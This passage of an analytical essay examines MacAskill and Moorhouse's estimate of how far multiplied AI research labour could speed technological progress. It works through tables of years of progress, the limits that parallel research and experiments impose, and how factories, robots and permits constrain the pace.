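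MacAskill and Moorhouse define a year of normal progress as a 1.25% rise in productivity. The table shows solutions to their equation for research effort that grows steadily over ten years. The last column includes their adjustment for laboratories and other physical inputs, which gives thinking a weight of 70% and assumes that the physical inputs don't grow.

| Rise in research labour over ten years | Years of normal progress | With fixed physical inputs |
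|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 43 | 27 |
| 1,000 times | 81 | 46 |
| 10,000 times | 126 | 72 |
| 10 million times | 280 | 171 |

A 1,000-fold rise in labour would make technology 2.7 times as productive by the end of the decade, compared with 1.13 times in a normal decade. If physical inputs stayed fixed, technology would become 1.8 times as productive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own results are somewhat higher, probably because they calculate in yearly steps. They find that a rise of about 1,000-fold is enough for a century of progress, and that a 10 million-fold rise gives more than 300 years of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical inputs. On either set of figures, their argument holds mainly because they expect AI labour to grow by a factor of millions.

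The result also depends on how much research can happen in parallel. In a footnote, they consider a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because extra researchers eventually can only wait for experiments. A 10 million-fold rise in labour then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and a 1,000-fold rise makes it 6 times as fast, before ideas get any harder to find. They accept that in this version the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

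A 1,000-fold gain in effective compute may add even less labour than the table's second row shows. In Greenblatt's conversion, labour rises 53-fold. If all research labour rose by that factor while physical inputs stayed fixed, technology would at first improve about 8 times as fast. This estimate leaves out the gain in skill, which could matter more than the extra copies but has no agreed value in the equation.

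### Experiments, factories and permits

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why physical limits might not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine did not. AI could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments.

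I find the argument about fast-moving fields less convincing than the one about better experiments. When a field becomes much more productive, it can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in the United States, and slower fields then count for more of the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this effect in a footnote. Better experiments would help in the slow fields themselves, but some results would still take time. To learn what a drug does to patients after five years, researchers have to wait five years or accept weaker evidence.

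Building new technology also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that advanced factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took only ten months. In their example, each automated factory can build another in two years. If three-quarters do, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase in factories would take 25 years, while Forethought's central estimate for the same gain in effective compute is about seven months.

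Robots could shorten this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could do $250,000 worth of manual labour a year and pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes robots can already replace people in such jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, without capable robots the explosion would gradually stop once extra thinking was no longer useful, perhaps when everyone already had 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision.

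Governments could slow construction further by requiring permits and safety reviews. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that delays would be very costly, and that a country that waived its permits could soon have most of the world's industry. That gives governments a strong incentive to move faster, but power plants, mines and factories would still have to be built in the right order.

Greenblatt gives about even odds that AI could overcome most of these obstacles within a year after a millionfold gain. He thinks it might by then achieve something as transformative as manufacturing objects with atomic precision. He says he is very uncertain, and his estimate assumes a gain 1,000 times larger than the thousandfold gain considered here.
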